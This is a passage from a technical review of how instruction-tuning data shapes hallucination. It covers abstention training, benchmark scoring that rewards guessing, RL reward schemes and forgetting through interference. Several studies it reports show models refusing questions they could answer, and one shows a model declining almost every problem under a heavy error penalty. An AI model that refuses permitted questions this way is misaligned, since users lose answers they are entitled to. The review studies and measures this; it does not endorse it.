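where s_task measures agreement with the reference answer, and s is faithfulness for document tasks or instruction following for the rest. The model trains again on the best answer to each prompt. As in *FLAME*, the student writes the answers and documents help to choose between them, but here the student also has the document in its prompt. The reported gain in faithfulness may be too large, because the same automatic measure helped choose the training answers and then graded the result.

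### Strict and adaptive use of documents

*FaithDial* trained models to use only the given text and to say when it lacks the answer. On 200 questions that the text could not answer, the best model trained on the corrected data responded suitably 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data with a method for dropping noisy examples. Answers that follow this strict rule are also easy to trace to their source. But a model that follows it will repeat an error in the text, such as a misprinted year in a guidebook, even if it has learned the right year.

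An adaptive rule would let a model correct the document it is given. Han and colleagues tried such a rule in the prompt, telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On one set of questions, GPT-4o then accepted false paragraphs 69% less often than before, and GPT-4o mini 20% less often. The four open models hardly changed. The instruction was evidently not enough for some models, which may need training to overrule a document.

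Suitable training data would be hard to write because the examples would have to show the student rejecting a misprint but accepting a new document that contradicts outdated knowledge. The teacher would have to determine which source is right, so its own mistakes could enter the data again. A teacher that answers strictly from the document only has to read it correctly.

Experiments on training data have not settled which rule works better. The strict and adaptive styles scored almost the same in *FANNO*, whose student models never saw the documents. *HSS-Synth* found that adaptive answers improved reading comprehension, but compared them with answers written without a source document, not with strict ones.

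The better rule probably depends on the use. A tool that summarises contracts should report a strange clause as written, but an assistant that reads web pages needs some way to reject false claims.

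## Training answers that admit ignorance

According to the blind-guess hypothesis, how a student model responds to a question it cannot answer depends on the training records that were unfamiliar to it. Developers could therefore rewrite those records so that the student says "I don't know" instead of inventing a fact. The cautious answers in *FANNO* may not teach this, because they reflect what the teacher model didn't know, and a refusal is useful training only if the student doesn't know the answer either.

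Suppose a teacher can answer 85 of 100 training questions and declines the other 15, while the student can answer 60. If the student knows the answers to 3 of those 15, those three refusals train it to withhold answers it knows. The other 12 refusals are useful, but the teacher confidently answers another 28 questions that the student cannot. Only 30% of the 40 questions the student cannot answer are therefore paired with a refusal, and the blind-guess hypothesis predicts that it will decline about 30% of new questions it cannot answer. A better teacher would make this worse, because it would decline fewer questions while the student would know no more than before.

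The cautious answers in *FANNO* scored almost the same as the direct ones, but its multiple-choice tests gave no credit for declining to answer, so they could not have shown a benefit from caution.

### Placing the refusals

Kang and colleagues tested whether the placement of refusals matters. They gave Llama-2-7B a few solved examples, sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question, and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then tuned the model on three versions of the data.

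| Training answers | Result as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers to every question | More wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More refusals |
| The same share of "I don't know", placed at random | No change in how the model responded |

The last two versions contained the same number of refusals, so seeing refusals often is not enough to teach a student when to decline. A real teacher falls somewhere between these two cases, because a small student will also lack many of the facts that the teacher lacks.

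### Building the data from the student's own answers

Developers have to question the student before training it so that they can attach refusals to the right questions. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the student answer each training question once. They kept the reference answer in every record and added "I am sure" if the student had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The student learns to report doubt, but it still practises stating facts it did not know, which is what Schulman and Goldberg warned against. In a second version, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

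Zhang and colleagues scored the main version by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are the ones most often right. On MMLU subjects that were in the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary tuning. But on one set of facts from new domains, LLaMA-7B scored lower than it did after ordinary tuning, 74.6 against 78.1. Average precision depends only on how the model ranks its answers, so it does not measure how many answerable questions the model would refuse.

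Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) measured this cost in *Alignment for Honesty*. They asked Llama-2-13B-Chat each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times and calculated the share of correct answers. Their simplest method, Absolute, counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. For each known question, they used one of the model's correct answers, chosen at random, as the training answer. For every other question, they used an apology for not being able to answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these questions and answers in the usual way.

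Absolute counts a question as known even if the model gets it wrong nine times out of ten. Another method, Multisample, uses all ten answers, but replaces each wrong one with a refusal. If the model was right three times, the training data has three correct answers and seven refusals for that question. The student minimises its loss by giving a refusal a probability of about 0.7. Because the test used the model's most probable output, a student trained this way should decline most questions that it would get right less than half the time. A third method adds a phrase about the model's confidence to its answers to questions that count as known.

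| Method | Refused, of questions it could not answer | Refused, of questions it used to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary tuning, with an answer to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Permission to decline, in the prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

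Out of every 100 questions, the Multisample model refused about 12 that it used to get right, and avoided at most 18 errors. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points because the measure also counts newly correct answers and refusals that happen to contain the right answer. On a different set of factual questions, it refused a larger share of those it used to get right, 24.4%.

The methods also differed in how well they carried over to new subjects. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have learned about, the model refused to answer 86.2% of the time after Multisample training and 34.2% after Absolute. On another 1,000 questions that the original model always answered correctly, ordinary tuning cut accuracy to 87.7%, while all the honesty methods kept it near 96%. The model could hardly have known about a quarter of the answers used in ordinary tuning,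 which is further evidence that training on unfamiliar answers harms the model.

A model can also lack an answer because a document does not contain it. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) paired questions with documents and counted a question as unknown if its document did not answer it, regardless of what the student had already learned. In the first stage of the paper's uncertainty-sensitive tuning, the student only labeled each document "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, it trained on 300 answerable questions with extra instructions, such as which tense to use or how long the answer should be. This was meant to restore its ability to answer without making it ignore the instruction to decline. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat correctly answered or declined.

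| Training | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 58.3 |
| First stage | 52.4 | 84.4 |
| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77.0 | 20.9 |
| Both stages | 79.7 | 93.0 |

The first stage alone lowered the score on answerable questions by 27 points, which the second stage recovered. For Gemma-3-12B, a newer model, however, the full method raised the score on unanswerable questions from 57.4 to 79.9 but lowered the score on answerable ones from 94.2 to 84.7.

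Too many refusals in the training data can reduce a model's accuracy, even when they are well placed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy fell significantly when refusals replaced 30% of the training answers at random, and fell by a similar amount when the model's own errors determined which answers to replace. For the second method, it suggests keeping refusals to about 20–30% of the data.

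### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Whether refusing to answer is worthwhile depends on how much an error matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 test questions and guesses right on one in ten of the others. If it always answers, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. A more cautious version declines 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't know, but also 5 that it does. It answers the 55 remaining questions it knows and guesses on the other 10, so it gets 56 right and 9 wrong.

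| | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | 56 |
| Wrong | 36 | 9 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Score by accuracy alone | 64 | 56 |
| Score with 1 point off for each error | 28 | 47 |
| Score with 3 points off for each error | −44 | 29 |

The cautious student scores 8 points lower on accuracy than the student that guesses, even though it makes a quarter as many errors. It scores higher if each error is penalized by more than about 0.3 points. Needless refusals explain only part of the accuracy gap. If the cautious student had declined exactly the 40 questions it did not know, it would have scored 60, still less than the student that guesses.

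Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because of how benchmarks score answers. Under ordinary scoring, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1−t) points for an error. Answering then beats declining when

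$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t$$

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

Stating the target matters because no fixed level of caution suits every penalty. A third student that declined all 40 unknown questions and 20 known ones would score 40 under any penalty. That is worse than the cautious student's 47 when an error loses one point, but better than its 29 when an error loses three. Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the main benchmarks because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the scores that reward guessing. But the remedy assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right, and a new scoring rule does not give it that ability.

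### Rewards for declining

The same arithmetic applies to the rewards in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one experiment, they also took away 3 points for declining, so a guess could never do worse than a refusal. In the other, declining scored 0, so guessing had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the model trained in the first experiment guessed more and the model trained in the second declined more, both on TriviaQA and on MMLU with an added option to abstain.

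Other reward schemes set a different threshold for answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes *TruthRL* as giving 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward r for declining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

A model writing a biography can show its ignorance of a detail by leaving it out. Kang and colleagues extended their scheme to long answers by adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every claim during training would have been slow, so they trained a second model to predict the rewards. If this reward model's training data contains many true claims that it cannot verify, it learns to guess that unfamiliar claims are true. The researchers avoided this by training it on answers written by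 its own base model, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false.

With this more conservative reward model, 64% of the facts in the student model's biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% after supervised tuning alone. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The model did not state fewer true facts, although its answers became less detailed on unfamiliar subjects. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and its owner Jimmy. The conservatively trained model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right.

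Penalizing errors does not always teach a model to judge each question separately. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. Before this training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering and declining would earn the same average score at a penalty of about 2.34 points (0.701/0.299).

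With a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1–3% of new problems. With four times the penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. At a penalty 25% above the break-even point, it still answered 94%, because practice had raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile. It was slightly selective here, declining 11% of the problems it had found hard and 1% of the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov used one small model, with one or two runs for each penalty, but their results show how easily a strong penalty can make a model decline nearly everything rather than just be more cautious.

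### Tests of newer models

Larger and more capable models are not reliably better at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One is how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not given. Larger Llama models declined such questions almost exactly as often as smaller ones. Two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without this tuning. The tuned models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

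Nobody could work out the dog's dose without its weight, so this question tests whether a model notices missing information, which is a different skill from noticing a gap in its own knowledge. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) came closer to testing the second skill by asking 27 models about features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date. They separately checked for signs that the models had already learned the answers. The larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting ignorance.

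In many of the failures, the model denied that the thing it was asked about existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would give none. The armour was in the game, but was too recent to appear in the model's sources. Without retrieved documents, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance, by 14 percentage points on average, and mostly replaced the admissions with denials. The findings on reasoning and release date depend on how strictly one defines an admission of ignorance, since they changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as admissions.

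### Whether reinforcement learning erases refusals

Later training can undo a model's training to decline questions it can't answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on ordinary questions cut correct refusals from 84.4% to 20.9%. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if it treats a refusal as a failure. Kang and colleagues used supervised training to make models say "I don't know" 40% of the time, then applied reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The model trained with a reward that penalized declining as heavily as a wrong answer guessed on unfamiliar questions.

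The effect also appears in a model trained for general use. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Overall, the stages made the model better at declining to answer, except on questions with missing context. But the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse at this.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. Their starting models had not been specially trained to decline questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals that developers have deliberately taught.

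As a remedy, the researchers also tried replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining them. Another model made these problems by removing or changing information in real ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the changes correct, so the model being trained may sometimes have been rewarded for refusing a solvable problem.

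| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

The remedy hardly worked on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. The larger models did well on the factual questions, even though all the added problems were mathematical. However, the comparison included no answerable factual questions, only answerable mathematical ones, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would have done just as well.

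## Why learning unfamiliar answers causes errors elsewhere

Gekhman and colleagues found that training a student on unfamiliar answers makes it fail at questions it used to get right. Replacing those answers with refusals can teach the student when to decline, but it doesn't explain why these failures occur. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and the evidence on lost knowledge mostly favours one of them, that new facts disturb similar old ones. That evidence doesn't show how a student learns to make up answers when it never knew the correct ones.

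### Three explanations

The student may be learning to guess, as Schulman and Goldberg warned, and then guessing even about facts it has stored. It may instead be running out of capacity. If pretraining has almost filled its parameters, it can store new facts only by overwriting old ones. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts that the student represents in a similar way, so that learning about one town changes its answers about another.

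| Explanation | Which old answers should suffer | Effect of adding more new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copied guessing | Any, whatever the new facts are about | More practice at guessing, so more errors |
| Limited capacity | Many, across all subjects | More loss as storage fills up |
| Interference | Mainly those that resemble the new facts | More loss, but only if the new facts resemble old ones |

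All three could be partly true, but they predict different results if researchers change only the names in the new facts.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues ran this test in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on invented answers to the question "Which country is X located in?" In one version, X was a name made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, it was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned real countries to these names and identifiers at random, in roughly equal numbers. For real places the model had known, they measured how far accuracy fell from its peak during training.

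A million new facts with town-like names lowered accuracy by 39 points. When the new facts used identifiers instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand facts or a million. The model learned all the new facts in both versions, so the smaller drop with identifiers was not due to a failure to learn those facts.

The kind of answer made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, a million town-like names still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers caused a drop of about 4.

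In a further test, the researchers varied the resemblance in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each town-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity in the table is the average cosine between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities, where 1 means the same direction.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities before tuning | Accuracy lost (points) |
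|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Town-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Town-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Town-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose with similarity, and because the researchers measured similarity before tuning, the training itself cannot have produced this order.

Limited capacity does not explain these results well. Storing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so storing a million such facts takes fewer than 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at least 3 billion bits for a model of this size. The new facts would need less than 0.3% of that capacity, far too little to account for a 39-point loss.

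Capacity can matter when a model is small and nearly full. Marek and colleagues pretrained a six-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, after which it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as training penalised changes to its earlier predictions. But a second language contains much more information than the unfamiliar facts in an ordinary tuning set.

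The identifier result is also evidence against a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions, but it doesn't rule out a narrower habit. A model could learn to guess whenever it reads an unfamiliar town-like name, and sometimes mistake a real town's name for an unfamiliar one. The prefix "Loc_" would stop this habit from spreading to real towns, and the harm would again increase with similarity.

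Measurements of the model's internal representations fit the interference explanation somewhat better. During the first pass through the data, the representations of known places moved by about 5% (measured as one minus the cosine similarity), regardless of the type of name used in the new facts. They then stopped moving when the new names were identifiers, but kept moving, to about 11%, when the names resembled those of towns. They also changed position relative to each other, which suggests that the new facts affected some places more than others.

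### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with an associative memory, a simple model in which every subject has a key and every answer has an output direction. The key k is the list of numbers that represents the subject inside the model. To score a possible answer y for a subject x, the memory W combines the two:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

where u_y is the direction for answer y. The model gives the answer with the highest score. For Milan, that should be Italy.

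Now suppose training adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the score of answer y for Milan by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current answer probabilities for Bergadena. The first product is the push towards Greece. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that push also applies to Milan.

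Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the country Milan is in, and learning that a new town is in Greece raises Greece by 1 point relative to Italy for that town. If the town's key has an overlap of 0.6 with Milan's, Greece also gains 0.6 points on Italy for Milan. After four such towns, Greece has gained 2.4 points and the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.02, this would take more than 100 towns.

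In the experiment, the new towns were in many different countries, so their pushes partly cancelled out. What remains still grows with the number of facts. The researchers estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{j}\rho_j^2$$

where m is the lead of the right answer before tuning, ρ_j is the overlap with new fact j, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely if the model was confident of the old answer.

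The prediction about confidence mostly holds. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points on facts they had known only partly, and by 11 to 12 points on facts they had known well. The least-known facts are an exception. On facts that Qwen 2.5-1.5B had almost never got right, training only on well-known facts cut accuracy from about 16% to 5%, even though there were no new facts to interfere. Adding unknown facts to the training kept accuracy near 14%.

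The formula also fails if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would give S a value of at least 200,000. For 10,000 town-like names, S could be at most 10,000, because no cosine exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they lowered the score by at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the town-like names.

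A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from something all the names share, such as appearing in the same question. With the countries spread evenly, pushes through this shared part raise all of them about equally and leave their order unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. The formula also treats the keys as fixed, although their measurements show that the representations moved.

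### Facts the model has lost and facts it can recover

A wrong answer after tuning does not prove that the old fact is gone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the part that all keys have in common from the part that belongs to one fact:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The direction μ is the same for every fact, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training pushes every representation towards that part through μ. Old facts whose answers are in other parts of the vocabulary then become inaccessible, though the differences between their representations remain. Changes through e_i are slower and damage individual facts.

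The researchers tested this on a transformer (the usual design for language models) that they had trained on invented biographies. They divided the possible answers into two halves and assigned one group of the invented people answers from the first half. When they then tuned the model on new people with answers from the second half, its recall of the first group's answers collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

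This may not contradict Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the kind of answer hardly matters. They measured the loss after the model had learned all the new facts, and a temporary collapse could have reversed by then.

In OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, recall again collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Recall did not recover when the new facts were about real products whose makers the model did not know. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to a car company. The common push keeps helping with such facts, so training never reverses it. The unfamiliar facts in ordinary instruction data are probably more like the products than the invented people.

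Much of the loss was still reversible. The researchers removed the strongest direction of the change that tuning had made to each weight matrix in the model's main layers. The model then recovered most of the old facts but lost some of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay with an artificial grammar. When they left some rules out of the tuning data, the model soon stopped using them to produce text, but it could still use them to interpret text until much later in training.

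### Types of fact that are entirely unknown

The way unknown facts are grouped matters as well as their number. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those it knew and tested it on the other 1,000. In each of four other versions of the tuning data, they replaced all the facts of one type with facts about people the model had never seen.

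| Type replaced with unknown facts | Accuracy on that type, all facts known | Accuracy on that type, after replacement | Accuracy on real-world questions, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

The model tuned only on known facts scored 19.9% on the real-world questions, so the damage spread beyond the invented people. Larger models also lost most of their accuracy on the replaced type after a single pass through the data (81% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B).

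Dang and colleagues then replaced only some of the known facts of a type with unknown ones, from 5% upwards. In one version they kept the remaining known facts, and in the other they removed them, so that the same number of unknown facts made up the whole type. The second version always did more damage, and the damage was already severe at 5%. A few unknown facts about universities can therefore do more harm if the data contains no familiar ones.

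Part of the difference on the replaced question type could come from lost practice, since a student model trained without familiar university questions doesn't practice recalling the universities it knows. Removing the known facts also made results worse on the real-world questions, but lost practice is a weaker explanation there.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began to state the fact. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Attention to the name fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell further when no facts of that type were known. This would make sense if the model were learning to guess. The name helps it find the answer if it has already learned about some of the people, but otherwise the name is of little use at first, and the question's wording indicates only what kind of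 answer to give.

The evidence that weaker attention causes the errors is mixed. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output greatly reduced errors on the replaced type and on the real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell even further under the penalty.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on new people. Its recall of the people it had already learned collapsed within a few hundred updates, while its attention stayed "remarkably stable". They reproduced the collapse in a network with no attention layers and attributed it to the feed-forward layers, which store many of a model's facts. They used biographies, while Dang and colleagues used question answering, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

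### Spread through similar wording

Dang and colleagues also tested whether errors spread to questions with similar meaning or to questions with similar wording. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unfamiliar people, then tested it on rewritten versions of each task about familiar people. One original task was to determine whether a person's birth year was an odd number. Replacing "odd" with "even" changes the meaning but little of the wording, while asking whether the year can "be classified under the category of odd values" changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

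| Test question compared with the training task | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The harm depended much more on the question's wording than on its meaning. Kaplan and colleagues varied the name within a fixed question, and this experiment varied the question itself. In both, the harm was greatest where the text resembled the training data. Instruction data often repeats a few question templates, which could help errors spread.

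### Repair with a few known facts

If training on known facts strengthens attention to names, ending the training with some known facts might undo the damage. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. In the hardest case they tried, known facts made up the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data, and all the earlier facts were unknown.

With 20%, the model came close to one trained only on known facts and did slightly better on the real-world questions. The same records worked less well in shuffled order, so timing mattered as well as content. Even 5% worked much better at the end than mixed in.

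KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final records. A few facts about birth years cannot teach a model which universities people attended, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. If interference had erased that knowledge, the damage would be harder to repair this way. The result is consistent with both the reversible shift Palit and colleagues describe and a habit of ignoring the name, which some practice late in training could correct.

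### Details borrowed from similar records

The experiments with invented people and towns used short answers. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) examined where the invented details in a tuned model's longer answers came from. Four experts marked phrases in the answers that were false or did not help with the request. About 72% of these phrases also appeared in the tuning data.

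The experts then read the records containing a sample of 1,000 marked phrases and judged that 87% of the phrases came from a record about a similar idea. One model, asked for the largest and shortest words in English, drew on a record about the longest basketball tournament and another about the smallest atom. After tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the share was 13.9% of 500 phrases.

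Interference predicts this, since the wrong detail comes from a similar record, much as the wrong country for Milan comes from Bergadena. But tracing an error to a record depends heavily on judgement. Someone who has already seen the wrong answer may find a related record in a large dataset even if that record had no influence. A text match is also weak evidence by itself, because 81% of all answer words whose first token the base model had ranked below its top three appeared somewhere in the tuning data. Removing the suspected records and training again would be a stronger test.

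Ghosh and colleagues also found that training on long answers made models more likely to invent facts. A model tuned on LIMA's detailed answers often began correctly, then filled out the reply with made-up facts. The researchers had GPT-4 cut inessential information from LIMA's answers and tuned another copy of the model on the result. Its answers had less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, and the experts found fewer invented details. Some of the improvement must come from making fewer claims, but a model trained to stop early is also less likely to continue beyond the information it has learned.

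### How to separate guessing from interference

Interference is the best-supported explanation for why a model loses facts when it learns others about similar names, though some of that loss is reversible. The evidence against copied guessing, in which a model learns to guess by imitating answers it has no basis for, is much weaker. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning. Suppose a model has no information about Port Ellery. Before tuning, it declines to say when the lighthouse there opened, and afterwards it answers 1891. This error does not count, because the model had no correct answer to lose.

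Yet the blind-guess hypothesis is about these questions, and forgetting cannot explain why Kang and colleagues' student models guessed differently when the answers to unfamiliar training questions changed. The habit of guessing can also begin before tuning. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their model began to learn facts about some people in pretraining, it made overconfident predictions about people it had never seen.

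As a first test, researchers could check with little new work whether the models trained on random identifiers, which kept nearly all their old knowledge, had become more willing to answer questions that have no answer. *Stick to What You Know* uses a test called UnknownBench, which pairs such questions, some of them about invented things, with answerable ones. If the identifier-trained models invented more answers than before, they would have learned to guess without forgetting much.

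A fuller experiment would start with a student model that already declines questions about places it does not know, since training cannot make a model guess more often if it always guesses. Researchers would train it on invented towns, assigned to countries so that a guess based on similar town names would differ from a guess based on the most frequent country. For example, every town beginning with "Berg" could be in Greece and most other towns in Peru.

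| Test question | Prediction of interference | Prediction of copied guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A real city the student knew, with a name like the new ones | Often wrong, with the country of a similar new town | Still correct |
| An unknown town beginning with "Berg" | Greece | Mostly Peru |
| An unknown place unlike any in the training data | The student declines | Mostly Peru |

The predictions for guessing follow the blind-guess hypothesis, under which the student ignores names it does not recognise. Researchers could train a second copy on the same towns, with "I don't know" as every answer, to see how much of the change came from the invented countries. If both processes occurred, the student would put some known cities in Greece and many unknown places in Peru, and researchers could measure each effect.

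## Choosing, rewriting and training on the data

False training answers can teach a student model errors, and unfamiliar ones can make it guess or forget. These faults only partly overlap, so a developer with a flawed dataset has to decide which to fix. Suppose a dataset's 1,000 factual records divide as follows for one student.

| | Familiar to the student | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| True | 550 | 300 |
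| False | 50 | 100 |

A perfect check for truth would keep 850 records, 300 of them unfamiliar to the student. A perfect check for familiarity would keep 600, including 50 that repeat errors the student already makes. Using both would leave 550. A developer could also rewrite the faulty answers, or keep them and change the training to reduce the harm they do.

### Filtering by truth

Some false answers are easy to find. *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* (He, Garg and Mueller) used a language model to score the answers in Dolly-15k, a set of 15,000 records written by employees of the software company Databricks. One of the lowest-scoring answers gave Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil.

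The check also makes mistakes. It flagged an answer saying that the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on 10 January, and He and colleagues correct the date to 14 September. But World Hindi Day is on 10 January, and 14 September is India's own Hindi Day, so the original answer was arguably right. The article advertises a commercial tool and reports no training results.

Alpaca-Cleaned, a cleaned version of Alpaca, is common enough that PyTorch includes a function to load it, *alpaca_cleaned_dataset*, but there is little evidence on how much such cleaning helps. *FANNO* compared Alpaca-GPT4 with its cleaned version and found mixed results.

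### Filtering by familiarity

A familiarity filter needs a way to measure what the student knows. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, present one called NOVA. For each instruction q, the untuned student writes K answers. NOVA represents each answer by a list of d numbers, e_i, taken from the model's last layer at the answer's last token, and measures how widely the answers spread:

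$$F_{\text{ins}}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

Here Σ is the sample covariance matrix of the K lists (with K − 1 as the divisor). It measures how much each of the d numbers varies from answer to answer, and how much they vary together. A low F_ins means that the student keeps giving similar answers.

NOVA then groups the K answers by meaning. A separate model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and finds the group that best matches the training answer r. If that group has k members, the familiarity score is

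$$F_{\text{res}}(r) = \frac{k}{K}, \qquad F_{\text{familiarity}}(q,r) = \frac{F_{\text{res}}(r)}{F_{\text{ins}}(q)}$$

(The paper prints q and r the wrong way round in the last ratio.) Finally, NOVA ranks all the records by familiarity and again by quality, as judged by a model trained on expert preferences. It selects the records with the best average of the two ranks:

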